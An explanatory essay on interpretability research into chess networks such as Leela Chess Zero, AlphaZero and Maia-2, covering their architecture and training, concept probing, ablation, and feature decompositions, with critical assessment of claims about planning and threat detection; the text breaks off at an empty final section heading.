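# Reading a Chess Engine's Internal Computations as Tactical Reasoning

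## The network and what counts as tactical reasoning

Leela Chess Zero (Leela or LC0) is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a chess position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses both outputs to explore sequences of moves before the engine chooses its move. Without the search, the network can still play by choosing its most probable move, and it plays far better than most amateurs.

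Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, have examined this network closely and describe it in the vocabulary of chess players. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe internal computations that carry out "offensive planning and defensive evaluation". Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argue that the network represents future moves and that its present choice depends on them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, argue that it sometimes computes a winning move and then outputs a different one. Judging how exact these descriptions are requires some knowledge of how the network works and a statement of what each term implies.

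### The engine and its training

Leela has small output modules, called heads, on top of a shared network. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A separate search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, calls the network repeatedly. Starting from the position on the board, it follows a path of moves to a position it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and uses the result to revise its estimates for the moves along the path. Each pass adds one visit to those moves. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, moves with a higher policy probability or a better predicted outcome collect more visits, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

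The training follows the recipe of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. The engine plays games against itself with the search running. For each position in those games, training pushes the policy head's probabilities towards the shares of visits that the search gave to the available moves. If N(m) is the number of visits to move m, the target is π(m) = N(m) / Σ N(k), with the sum over all legal moves k, and training minimises the cross-entropy

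L = −Σ π(m) log p(m),

which is smallest when the network's probability p(m) equals π(m) for every move. A move that took 600 of 800 visits would have a target of 75%. The value head learns from the final result of the game.

The policy network therefore learns to give immediately an answer that a search reached by looking ahead. How it does this remains an open question. Jenner and colleagues illustrate two possibilities with a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces. A network might recognise how forks look on the board and favour them because they are often good. Or it might represent the capture that follows and choose the fork for that reason. Either method would bring the network closer to the search's visit counts, and a trained network could use different methods in different positions.

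### From the board to a move

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but it has a vector for each of the 64 squares on the board rather than for each piece of text. This difference matters a great deal for interpreting the network's computations.

Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues both study a network called T82. Its input for each square records which piece stands there, castling rights and similar facts, and which other squares at least one type of piece could reach from it in one move. The input labels pieces as the mover's or the opponent's rather than white or black, and the board is always oriented toward the player to move. A linear map turns each square's input into a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the square's residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

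Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small standard network). Attention heads, which have nothing to do with the policy and value heads, move information from some squares to others. For a receiving square i, a head computes a weight A(i,j) for every square j and adds up what the squares send:

output(i) = Σ A(i,j) v(j), with A(i,j) = softmax of [ q(i)·k(j) / √d + g(i,j) ] over j.

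The head derives the query q(i) from the receiving square, and the key k(j) and the content to pass on, v(j), from the sending square. Each of these vectors has d entries, and d is 32 in T82. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the weights for each receiving square add up to one. The extra term g(i,j) comes from smolgen, a module specific to Leela that takes in the whole board and adjusts the score of every pair of squares. The MLP then transforms each square's vector separately. A forward pass is one run of a position through the network, from input to move probabilities. T82 has 24 attention heads in each of its 15 layers, 360 in all, and every head has 64 × 64 weights, so one forward pass involves about 1.5 million attention weights.

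After the last layer, the policy head computes two vectors for every square, one for the square as a place to leave and one for the square as a place to land. The score of a move is the product of the two that belong to it:

z(s→t) = a(s)·b(t),

where s is the source square and t the target square. The policy head then rules out illegal moves and applies a softmax to the remaining scores to get probabilities. Promoting pawns need some extra machinery, which changes nothing of importance here.

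Jenner and colleagues' running example is a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The network's last step computes the knight move's score from only the final vectors of the knight's source square and g6. Anything the network has computed about the rook can therefore affect that score only after attention has moved it to one of those two squares. This tells an investigator where to look for the information and which kind of component must have moved it.

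The value head shrinks each square's vector to 32 numbers, joins all 64 vectors into one, and computes the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from that. Both heads take their input from the same layers, so a computation in those layers may serve either head or both.

T82 has a width of 768 numbers per square and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of the language model GPT-2. It learned from search results produced by an earlier Leela model. Lin and colleagues study BT4, a related network that is newer and stronger. BT4 also has 15 layers, but its width is 1,024 and it has 32 attention heads per layer. Its policy head also scores a move from its source and target squares. The two networks are similar enough that a finding in one is a good reason to look for it in the other, but they were trained separately, so a component of BT4 may not have a counterpart in T82.

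The original T82 takes the last eight board positions as input. Jenner and colleagues wanted to alter positions one piece at a time without inventing a matching history, so they briefly retrained their copy to behave the same with or without past positions, and found no loss of strength. This change matters especially for threats because, as they point out, the opponent's last move can reveal what the opponent intends. Their copy doesn't use that clue, so anything it computes about a threat has to come from the current position.

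### Strength with and without search

The complete engine is superhuman. Jenner and colleagues rank it as the strongest engine built on Monte Carlo tree search and a rival to Stockfish, the classical engine, for strongest overall. Claims about the network's internal reasoning apply only to the network without search, which is much weaker.

How much weaker the network is without search is not entirely settled, but "grandmaster-level" is a generous description of the reported ratings. Jenner and colleagues point to a Lichess bot that used only a Leela policy network, slightly smaller than T82, and reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid games. They place it clearly below the best humans. Sandmann and colleagues ran T82 itself on Lichess and got 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid, though their bot sampled its first five moves from the network's probabilities to vary the openings. In their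 own tournament between versions of the network cut off at different depths, the full T82 was rated 2268.

Lin and colleagues also use the grandmaster label for BT4. They report that it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, which is too few games against too weak an opponent to distinguish a grandmaster from a master. Their test on mating puzzles from Lichess is more informative. Chess players count only the winner's moves in "mate in two", so the table also gives the total number of moves by both sides.

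| Puzzle | Moves by both sides | Positions tested | BT4 correct, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in one | 1 | 20,000 | 99.6% |
| Mate in two | 3 | 20,000 | 97.0% |
| Mate in three | 5 | 20,000 | 89.0% |
| Mate in four | 7 | 20,000 | 77.6% |
| Mate in five | 9 | 5,000 | 70.7% |

These are impressive figures for a single forward pass, but they are weak evidence about how the network finds the moves. Forced mates tend to begin with a check, a capture or a sacrifice, so a player who was good at spotting such moves would find many of the right first moves without calculating the full mate. Longer mates are also harder in other ways, so the decline with depth fits pattern recognition as well as it fits calculation of limited depth. A program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would score 100% on mate-in-one positions. BT4 missed about 80 of the 20,000, so its computation does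 not reliably amount to an exhaustive check even one move deep.

### When talk about a program predicts its play

People who work with chess programs have long spoken of them as holding opinions. In *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) recalls how the designer of one chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program had many levels of explicit representation, but nothing in them meant "I should get my queen out early". The tendency arose from the program's other computations.

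Dennett was reviewing Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, which holds that to have a belief is to have a sentence-like representation of it in the head. The chess program was a counterexample, showing that a description in terms of beliefs can be useful for prediction without matching any particular internal state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the usual reply, which separates the rules by which a system operates from the data they operate on. Any computing device must have some built-in rules, which need not be stated anywhere in the device, but the data must be present for the rules to act on them. On this view, bringing the queen out early is an unstated rule, and the program's record of where the pieces stand is data.

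That distinction carries over to Leela fairly well. The network's weights are the same for every position, while its activations, the numbers it computes when choosing a move, are recomputed each time. A general tendency to sacrifice pieces near the enemy king could be spread through the weights without any activation representing it. "Leela likes to attack" would then be true in the same way as the remark about the queen. "Leela plays the knight to g6 because the rook will mate on h4" is a claim about one position, and it describes a step in the computation only if some activation in that forward pass represents the rook's move.

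### Tests for planning, threat detection and defensive evaluation

To plan, the network has to represent a future move, and that representation has to affect its present choice. Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead. In the g6 puzzle, some activation must represent the rook's arrival on h4 after the exchange, and disrupting that activation must make the knight move less likely. The network scores all legal moves at the same time, so an activation that concerns the rook and h4 might only reflect the option of playing the rook there now. In that case, weakening the activation should make the knight move more likely, because the two moves compete.

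A network could pass the test for planning by following a single line of play. Human players normally do more when they plan, comparing several lines and dropping the ones that fail. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing different lines, and say that they did not test for it.

Threat detection requires a state that tracks what the opponent threatens and that changes the choice of move. Tracking is the harder requirement to establish, because an enemy queen near the king often accompanies a threat of mate, so a state that responds only to the queen's nearness will look like a threat detector in most positions. Positions where a pawn blocks the queen's path can distinguish the two, since a queen detector should still be active there but a threat detector should not. If the state passes this test, suppressing it in a position with a real threat should make the network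 more likely to ignore the danger, and adding it where no threat exists should produce a needless defensive move. None of this requires planning, because the current board shows whether the line from queen to king is open, and a network can register that without representing any sequence of moves.

Defensive evaluation requires the same kind of state about what is guarded. A queen that captures a pawn next to the enemy king may give mate if no piece can take it, but may be lost if one can. The state must differ between these cases, and changing it must change how strongly the network favours the capture. However, a piece can cover a square without being able to capture there. A pinned rook, for example, may be in line with the queen but unable to take it legally because leaving the line of the pin would expose its own king. A state that tracks only the rook's lines of movement therefore registers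 coverage, which is only part of evaluating a defence.

### Decoding, use and prediction

Evidence for any of these claims can meet one or more of three standards: an observer can decode the information from the activations, the network uses that information, and the description predicts new cases.

Decoding usually relies on a probe, a small model trained to read a given fact off the network's activations. The input contains the complete position, which determines every fact about checks, threats and guards, so a powerful enough probe could work out the answer by itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple. They can also train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, as Jenner and colleagues do, to see how much of its accuracy comes from the probe itself. Even a clean result does not show whether the network uses the information. Jenner and colleagues make this point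 about earlier work on language models, which found that upcoming words could be partly decoded but did not focus on whether this information influenced the current prediction.

To show that the network uses the information in an activation, an experimenter has to change the activation and observe the output. If removing the information about h4 makes the knight move much less likely, the network was relying on something in that activation, but not necessarily on the rook's mating move. An activation can carry several facts at once, so an intervention that removes information about the mating move may also remove the information that a file is open. Comparing the result with interventions of similar size on other squares or components helps to separate a specific effect from general damage.

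An investigator who has studied one position can nearly always find an explanation that fits it. The explanation becomes informative when it predicts where a state will be active in positions that weren't used to write it, or what an intervention there will do. Lin and colleagues partly test some of their labels this way. They write an explicit chess rule for each of these labels, then count how often the rule holds where the component is active and how often the component is active where the rule holds.

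A claim can meet any one of these standards and fail the others. Dennett's designer made excellent predictions, but there was no matching state to decode or change. A probe may decode information about a threat that the network doesn't use to choose its move, and an intervention may make the network choose badly by changing a component that researchers have mislabelled. A sentence such as "the network saw the threat and defended against it" describes the computation only if a single state meets all three standards.

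### Ablation and log odds

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a component's contribution to zero. The component can be as large as an attention head or as small as one of its weights, the one from h4 to g6 for instance. Lin and colleagues work with features, units of a decomposition in which only a few are active on any square. If a feature has activation a and adds to the residual stream h in the direction W, they replace h by

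h + α·a·W.

Setting α = −1 cancels the feature's contribution, which is called ablation. Other values of α weaken, reverse or strengthen the contribution, and the general procedure is called steering.

Ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. Setting a component to zero may give it a value it never takes in normal play, and later layers may then go wrong for reasons unrelated to the information removed. A small effect does not prove that the network did not use the information. Lin and colleagues find features with similar functions in different layers, so removing any one of them may hardly affect the move.

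To measure an effect on a move with probability p, Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues use its log odds, log(p/(1−p)), with the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0. Lowering the log odds by 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%, and lowering them by 1.88 takes it from 50% to 13%. The scale suits the network because of the softmax. In terms of the move scores z, the log odds of move m are

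z(m) − log Σ exp z(k), with the sum over all the other legal moves k.

The log odds of a move m compare its probability with the total probability of all the other moves. An intervention that lowers only m's score lowers its log odds by the same amount, whatever its probability was before.

Lin and colleagues report most of their effects as changes in probability, which are easier to picture than changes in log odds. But the same change in probability can be a small or large change in log odds, depending on the starting point. A fall from 50% to 40% is a drop of about 0.4 in log odds, while a fall from 11% to 1%, also ten percentage points, is a drop of 2.5.

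## Finding human chess concepts with probes

Chess players have names for many features of a position, such as pins, forks, passed pawns and exposed kings. Engine programmers have turned many of these ideas into code that scores any position. A researcher can use this code to label thousands of positions, then test whether a probe can recover the labels from a network's activations. Later work builds on a study of AlphaZero, whose training recipe Leela follows.

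### Training and scoring a linear probe

For this purpose, a concept is any function c that assigns a number to a position. It can be a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen, or a graded score, such as how exposed a king is. To probe a layer for the concept, an experimenter runs many positions through the network, records the layer's activations z for each, and fits a weighted sum

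g(z) = w·z + b

that comes as close as possible to c. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe passes the sum through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to turn it into a probability.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, choose the weights that minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(z) − c)² + λ (Σ |w(i)| + |b|),

where the first sum runs over N training positions and the second over the probe's weights. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. Each layer of AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations, and without this penalty a probe could fit accidents of the training positions.

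They then score the probe on positions it has not seen. For graded concepts the score is

r² = 1 − Σ (c − g(z))² / Σ (c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A probe that always guessed the average would get 0, and a perfect probe would get 1. For yes-or-no concepts they use equal numbers of positive and negative examples and report twice the accuracy minus one, which also gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection.

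A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can do little computation itself. For a bishop to be able to take a queen, the two pieces must share a diagonal and every square between them must be empty. A weighted sum of piece locations can't capture that combination of conditions in general. If a linear probe succeeds on a layer's activations but fails on the board input, the network has probably already combined some of this information and made it easier to extract.

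### AlphaZero and the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8

Stockfish 8 predates the Stockfish engine's use of a neural network. Its programmers wrote its evaluation by hand as a sum of terms for features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. The king-safety term depends on which pieces attack the squares around the king and how well pawns shelter it. The threats term covers dangers such as undefended pieces and pawn advances that would attack a more valuable piece. McGrath and colleagues took 93 scores from this evaluation, counting each side and phase of the game separately, and wrote 116 concepts of their own. They used both sets to label positions from 100,000 games in a chess database, then probed all 20 layers of AlphaZero's network at many points in a one-million-step training run.

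The total Stockfish score was surprisingly easy to decode. The probe did very badly early in training, began to improve after 16,000 steps, and reached an r² above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards by 64,000 steps. Many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

The probe for Stockfish's threats term had relatively low accuracy, which in the trained network peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. Probes for more specific threats did well, including one for whether the opponent could capture the queen. Another accurately detected whether the opponent could mate in one if it were their turn, and its accuracy rose throughout the network.

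The results for material depended on how the researchers defined it. Probes could read a count of one side's pieces throughout the network, even from the input. The difference between the two sides' counts became readable only as the network trained, and was easier to read in deeper layers. Probe accuracy for Stockfish's material score, which also adjusts for the position, peaked in an early layer and then declined. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses such information in an intermediate step and then discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

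"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" doesn't single out king safety when discussing the probe scores, but other parts of the study show when it began to matter. One analysis used six Stockfish terms to predict the value head's output and tracked their weights through training. The weight on material grew from 16,000 steps, and the weights on king safety, threats and mobility grew from 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, noticed a similar order when he compared games between versions of the network from different stages of training, before seeing the other results. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in understanding king safety in imbalanced positions. His assessment supports the timing, though the games also involved search, and the weights show only that the value output rose and fell with the king-safety term.

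McGrath and colleagues' strongest conclusion, that the network has learned to look at least one move ahead, rests on the probe for mate threats. They argue that detecting a mate threat requires looking ahead because the label depends on what the opponent could do next. The probe shows that the network's activations contain information about the opponent's possible mate. But the current position already determines whether the opponent has a mating move, and the study did not test whether the network used this information to choose its own move.

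These concepts may appear at different layers in Leela. AlphaZero's network is convolutional, so each step combines information only from neighbouring squares, and following a bishop's diagonal across the board takes several layers. When McGrath and colleagues decomposed the activations without concept labels, they found a pattern in the first layer that showed diagonal moves of three squares or fewer. In Leela's transformer, attention can connect any two squares within one layer, and the input already includes some information about how pieces move.

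### Stockfish's own network

Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small, shallow neural network, which immediately raised the engine's rating by 80 points. After a shared first layer, the network sends each position to one of eight sub-networks according to how many pieces remain. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed this network and compared its evaluations with those of Stockfish's hand-written code. They found that the network emphasises dynamic concepts and evaluates king safety differently from the hand-written code.

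This also matters for AlphaZero because it shows how far a strong evaluation can differ from Stockfish's definitions. Stockfish 8's king-safety term is one team's attempt to put a human idea into numbers, and no grandmaster's judgement matches it exactly. A low r² could mean that a network has no representation of king safety, or that it represents the same dangers but weighs them differently. McGrath and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their low scores on threats, since Stockfish's term combines the presence of a threat with an estimate of its importance.

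### Controls for what the probe itself learns

A probe learns whatever predicts the label, so it may succeed even if the network has learned nothing relevant. McGrath and colleagues ran two checks for this. They trained a probe to predict random numbers, since if it could do this on new positions, its other scores would be meaningless. They also trained a probe directly on the board input to see how much the network's processing had added.

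Even an untrained network combines its inputs in thousands of arbitrary ways, some of which may happen to help the probe, and neither check accounts for this. Jenner and colleagues, who probed Leela for future moves, accounted for it by also probing a network with random weights. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, describe the accuracy on an untrained network as a lower bound for judging a probe. In the AlphaZero study, the earliest stages of training serve nearly the same purpose. The probe for the total Stockfish score did very badly at those stages, so its later success must depend heavily on what the network learned. The count of one side's pieces was readable at every stage, so a high score for it isn't evidence of learning.

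These controls don't show whether the probe has found the intended concept or something that usually accompanies it. McGrath and colleagues found an example among the worst errors of their probe for Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Many were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search plays out exchanges before evaluating, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it. The probe had learned to predict Stockfish's score partly from information that Stockfish handles in its search rather than in its evaluation.

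A probe can also score low on a concept that the network encodes perfectly. Suppose a network marks a capturable queen with an activation on the queen's square. A probe limited to a few activations will choose the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore compared linear probes with small neural networks and decision trees, and recommend more complex probes where they are practical. But a more complex probe can compute more of the concept itself, which makes the comparison with an untrained network more important.

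### Concepts that are present but unused

Even a well-controlled probe can find information that has little effect on play. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this with Stockfish by training versions of its network, each on data with one concept removed, and measuring how much strength each version lost in games. The concepts included being the only side with a queen and having exactly five pawns on dark squares, which they expected to be useless. They found that a linear probe's accuracy was an unreliable guide to a concept's importance, and Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, describes the two as only moderately correlated.

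In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer demonstration with Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves. Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as an input, so it can imitate a beginner or an expert. Jiao and colleagues collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and switches to the best move as the rating rises. They then probed the network for 172 yes-or-no concepts, mostly about which pieces on which squares have more attackers than defenders.

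The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 rating levels. Probes trained at the highest level scored about 93% when tested at the lowest, so the network encodes the concepts in nearly the same way whichever rating level it imitates. But the share of correct moves rose from 14.4% in the lowest rating band to 89.4% in the highest band reported.

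Jiao and colleagues tested whether the weaker imitations contained enough information for better moves by retraining only the policy head, separately for each of 71 concepts. In a second experiment, they left the head unchanged and amplified features associated with the concept, using randomly chosen features as a control.

| Rating imitated | Best move, unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Policy head retrained |
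|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

A head trained only on the highest-rated imitation still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the rating mainly changes how the network uses its information about the concepts and has little effect on how much it has.

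The 82.8% figure probably overstates how much usable knowledge the weak imitation had. The positions kept for each concept were only those in which the best move acts on that concept and the lowest-rated prediction doesn't. For example, when the concept is an insufficiently defended enemy piece on e5, the right move captures on e5 in every position used to train or test the head, so the head could gain a lot just by learning to favour captures there. In all but the lowest band, heads trained for one concept did worse than the original on positions chosen for other concepts, which fits this explanation.

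Maia-2's design also partly explains the stability of the probes. The rating enters only in the network's last two main blocks, after an earlier part has processed the board without it, so concepts computed in that earlier part are available at every rating.

With the same weights and the same board, a probe can detect a threat equally well whether or not the network's move answers it. Leela has no rating input and its training favours strong moves, so it is probably less likely to leave a threat unanswered. But a probe's accuracy alone cannot show whether Leela's moves answer the threats the probe detects.

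### Concepts tied to familiar positions

A probe may also work only on the kind of position it was trained on. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces. The rules and strategic ideas are largely the same, but memorised openings are useless. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without search. Its rating is 2750 in ordinary chess, but it plays closer to amateur level in Chess960.

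The ordinary chess positions came from an existing collection labelled by strategic theme. For Chess960, players rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The table gives the accuracy of sparse linear probes, the best of the three kinds tested. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Concept | Ordinary chess only | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Chess960 only |
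|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing a/b/c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing f/g/h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in probe accuracy on Chess960 as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on conceptual understanding. But in their figures, the drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe, and accuracy generally remains above chance.

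The cause of the drop is also unclear, because Chess960 was unfamiliar to both the probe and the network. If knight outposts in the ordinary positions usually came with a certain pawn structure, the probe might have learned to detect that structure instead. It would then do worse on Chess960 even if the network recognised outposts perfectly.

Training new probes on Chess960 should remove this problem. The new probes did no better on average, but they had only 240 positions for training and testing, and the network has 1,024 activations where the probes read them. With so few positions, they would probably have scored lower even if the network does generalise. The network's weaker play in Chess960 makes a real failure to generalise plausible, but the probe results don't establish one.

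The study also compared layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. In layers 2 and 5, the sparse probe was about 80–85% accurate for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy for most concepts had fallen to 50–65%. In the Chess960 test, accuracy for central pawn play fell from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15, no better than guessing. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this decline as a shift from human-like to "alien" representations.

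There are more ordinary explanations for the drop in later layers. AlphaZero's threats and material scores also became less readable in later layers, where the network may already have finished using them. The linear probes read the activations only at the point in the input that represents the chosen move, so they would miss a concept stored elsewhere. The high scores in early layers are also hard to interpret, because those layers are close to the raw board and the study reports no comparison with an untrained network. The probes may be reading little more than where the pawns stand.

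### What a good result allows a reader to say

Suppose a linear probe on one of Leela's middle layers detects mate threats with 95% accuracy on new positions, while probes on the board input and on a randomly initialised Leela do much worse. We could then say that, for positions like those in the test, training has made information about mate threats, or about something that nearly always accompanies them, easy to extract at that layer.

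The result would not yet show that Leela played a defensive move because of the threat, or how much of the layer's activity the concept accounts for. A probe can detect only concepts that someone has already defined, and Leela may rely on others that players have no name for. Researchers have extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, but they had to start from the network's own activations to find them.

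## Splitting the computation into features and testing their labels

Unlike a probe, which starts with a chess label, Lin and colleagues' method breaks BT4's computation into many small parts without using any labels. The researchers then look at where each part is active and try to name it. Because they choose the names themselves, each one needs a test.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

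Each neuron in the MLPs takes a weighted sum of the entries in a square's vector, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and adds the result to the output along a fixed direction. Neurons are the obvious parts to name, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps a pinned knight in one position and a passed pawn in another, so no single name fits it.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more facts than they have dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation vector x with n entries as

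x = Σ a(j) f(j),

where the sum runs over m directions f(j), m is much larger than n, and nearly all the amounts a(j) are zero in any one case. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, so these directions must overlap, and each neuron picks up a little of many of them. The overlaps do little harm as long as few directions are in use at once. BT4 has 1,024 numbers for each square. There may well be more than 1,024 facts about a square that help in choosing a move, though only some of them hold at any one time.

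### Transcoders for the MLPs

Lin and colleagues train a transcoder for each of BT4's 15 MLPs. A transcoder is a second, wider network that learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. For the vector x of one square, it computes

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D.

The encoder first gives every feature a score, keeps the K highest, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining feature's fixed direction by that feature's activation and adds the results to get ŷ. Training brings ŷ close to the MLP's real output.

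A sparse autoencoder, the older and more common tool, has the same two steps but reconstructs its input activations. It can show what information is present at one point in the network. A transcoder feature describes a step of the computation, because its row of W_E determines what it responds to and its column of W_D determines what it adds to the square's vector.

Each transcoder has 16,384 features, 16 for every number in the square's vector, and K is 30, so fewer than 0.2% of the features are active on any square. The same features apply to all 64 squares, as does the same MLP, so a feature for an enemy knight can be active on f6 in one position and on b4 in another. Lin and colleagues trained the transcoders on 800 million square vectors, or about 12.5 million positions, from rated human games on Lichess, and set aside another 100 million vectors for analysis.

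### Sparse attention modules

Only attention moves information between squares, so a decomposition that left it out would miss most of the computation that relates one piece to another. To decompose attention, Lin and colleagues adapt Lorsa, a method from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

BT4 has 32 ordinary attention heads in each layer, and each of them passes a vector of 32 numbers from one square to another. One head can do several jobs, and several heads can share one job. Lorsa replaces them with a much larger number of very small heads, each of which passes a single number. For one such feature,

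v(j) = w_V · x(j)

z(i) = Σ A(i,j) v(j)

output(i) = z(i) W_O.

Here v(j) is the number square j sends, A(i,j) is the attention weight, as in an ordinary head, z(i) is the feature's activation on square i, and W_O is the fixed direction the feature adds there. As in a transcoder, only 30 features are active on each square. Lin and colleagues gave each attention layer 16,384 features, to match the transcoders. They also kept smolgen, the module that adjusts attention based on the whole board, and started training from BT4's query and key weights.

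The activation z(i) is a sum of terms from different squares, so an analyst can see how much each square contributes. Lin and colleagues call these terms the z-pattern. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2.4 on h6, and 2.1 of that comes from c1. If a bishop stands on c1 in one position after another, "squares my bishop can reach" is a sensible first guess at a label. A transcoder feature has no z-pattern, so an analyst has to label it from the squares where it is active.

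The method yields 491,520 features across two modules in each of 15 layers. Lin and colleagues believe they are the first to split both the attention and the MLPs of a whole transformer this way.

### How much of BT4 the features reproduce

The features only approximate BT4. One measure of the fit is explained variance, which works like the r² score for probes but compares a module's real output with its reconstruction from the features. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. Lin and colleagues report values above 0.6 for every module, with the lowest in the attention modules of the middle layers, so the features may miss up to 40% of the variation in a module's output across squares and positions.

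They also report that the average length of the error is below 30% of the average length of the output. This looks better than the explained variance partly because the output's length includes any constant part, which explained variance leaves out.

Ablation and steering change the real network's residual stream, so everything the features fail to capture stays in place, which limits how much the missing part affects these interventions. But a list of the features that influenced a move may be incomplete, since it can't include anything the replacement modules miss. A direct check would be to run BT4 with all 30 replacement modules in place of its own and count how often it still chose the same move. Lin and colleagues do not report this, and small errors in 30 successive modules could add up.

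### Writing a label and testing it

To name a feature, Lin and colleagues look at the squares where it is most active and, for attention features, at the z-patterns. They then write the proposed meaning as a rule a program can check. The rule for the simplest features is "active on an opponent's knight". Other rules combine conditions, such as a square next to the opponent's king where the player's queen could give check. Precision is the share of a feature's activations where its rule holds, and recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares where the feature is active.

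The table gives ten of their 21 tested features. Layers run from 0 to 14.

| Label | Module and layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | MLP, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | Attention, 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | MLP, 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Target square of the network's preferred move | MLP, 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
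| Source square of the network's preferred move | MLP, 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Opponent's rook's defensive coverage along a rank | Attention, 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Check threat by opponent's rook or queen on a semi-open file | Attention, 8 | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Checkmate target for the player's queen or rook | MLP, 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Rook or queen lost because of a check | MLP, 3 | 71.5% | 11.6% |
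| Opponent's queen's mate threat | MLP, 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Labels for single pieces and their movements fit well, but most tactical labels fit less well, with a precision of around 65–75%, low recall, or both. Testing labels as rules gives much better evidence than showing a few striking board diagrams, because a test can show where a label fails.

The percentages, however, apply to the rules, which can be looser than the labels. The feature labelled as a checkmate target is tested only by whether the queen or rook could give check on the square, so its 64.5% is a figure for checks, and the share of actual mates can be no higher. The rule for the semi-open file covers squares that a rook or queen could reach within two moves, with up to two pieces in the way. Many squares meet this condition, which makes high precision easier to achieve. The printed rule for the rook's coverage refers to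 the opponent's knight, presumably by mistake, since knights do not move along ranks.

A precision figure also needs a comparison with chance. Another feature in the full list is active on squares of the same colour as the player's king, with a precision of 100%. Half the board satisfies that rule, so a feature active on random squares would score 50%. The same random feature would score close to zero on the mate-threat rule, because mating squares are rare. Compared with chance, 67% for a mate threat is the more remarkable result. Lin and colleagues don't report these chance levels, though anyone with the rules could compute them.

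The 21 rules cover a tiny, deliberately chosen part of the 491,520 features. Lin and colleagues found that language models could not label features reliably, even when given the board and the active squares, so people have to do the labelling. Some features in their account of a single position have labels but are not covered by any of the 21 rules, including one for attack and defence around the pawns in front of a king.

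### What the mate-threat figures mean

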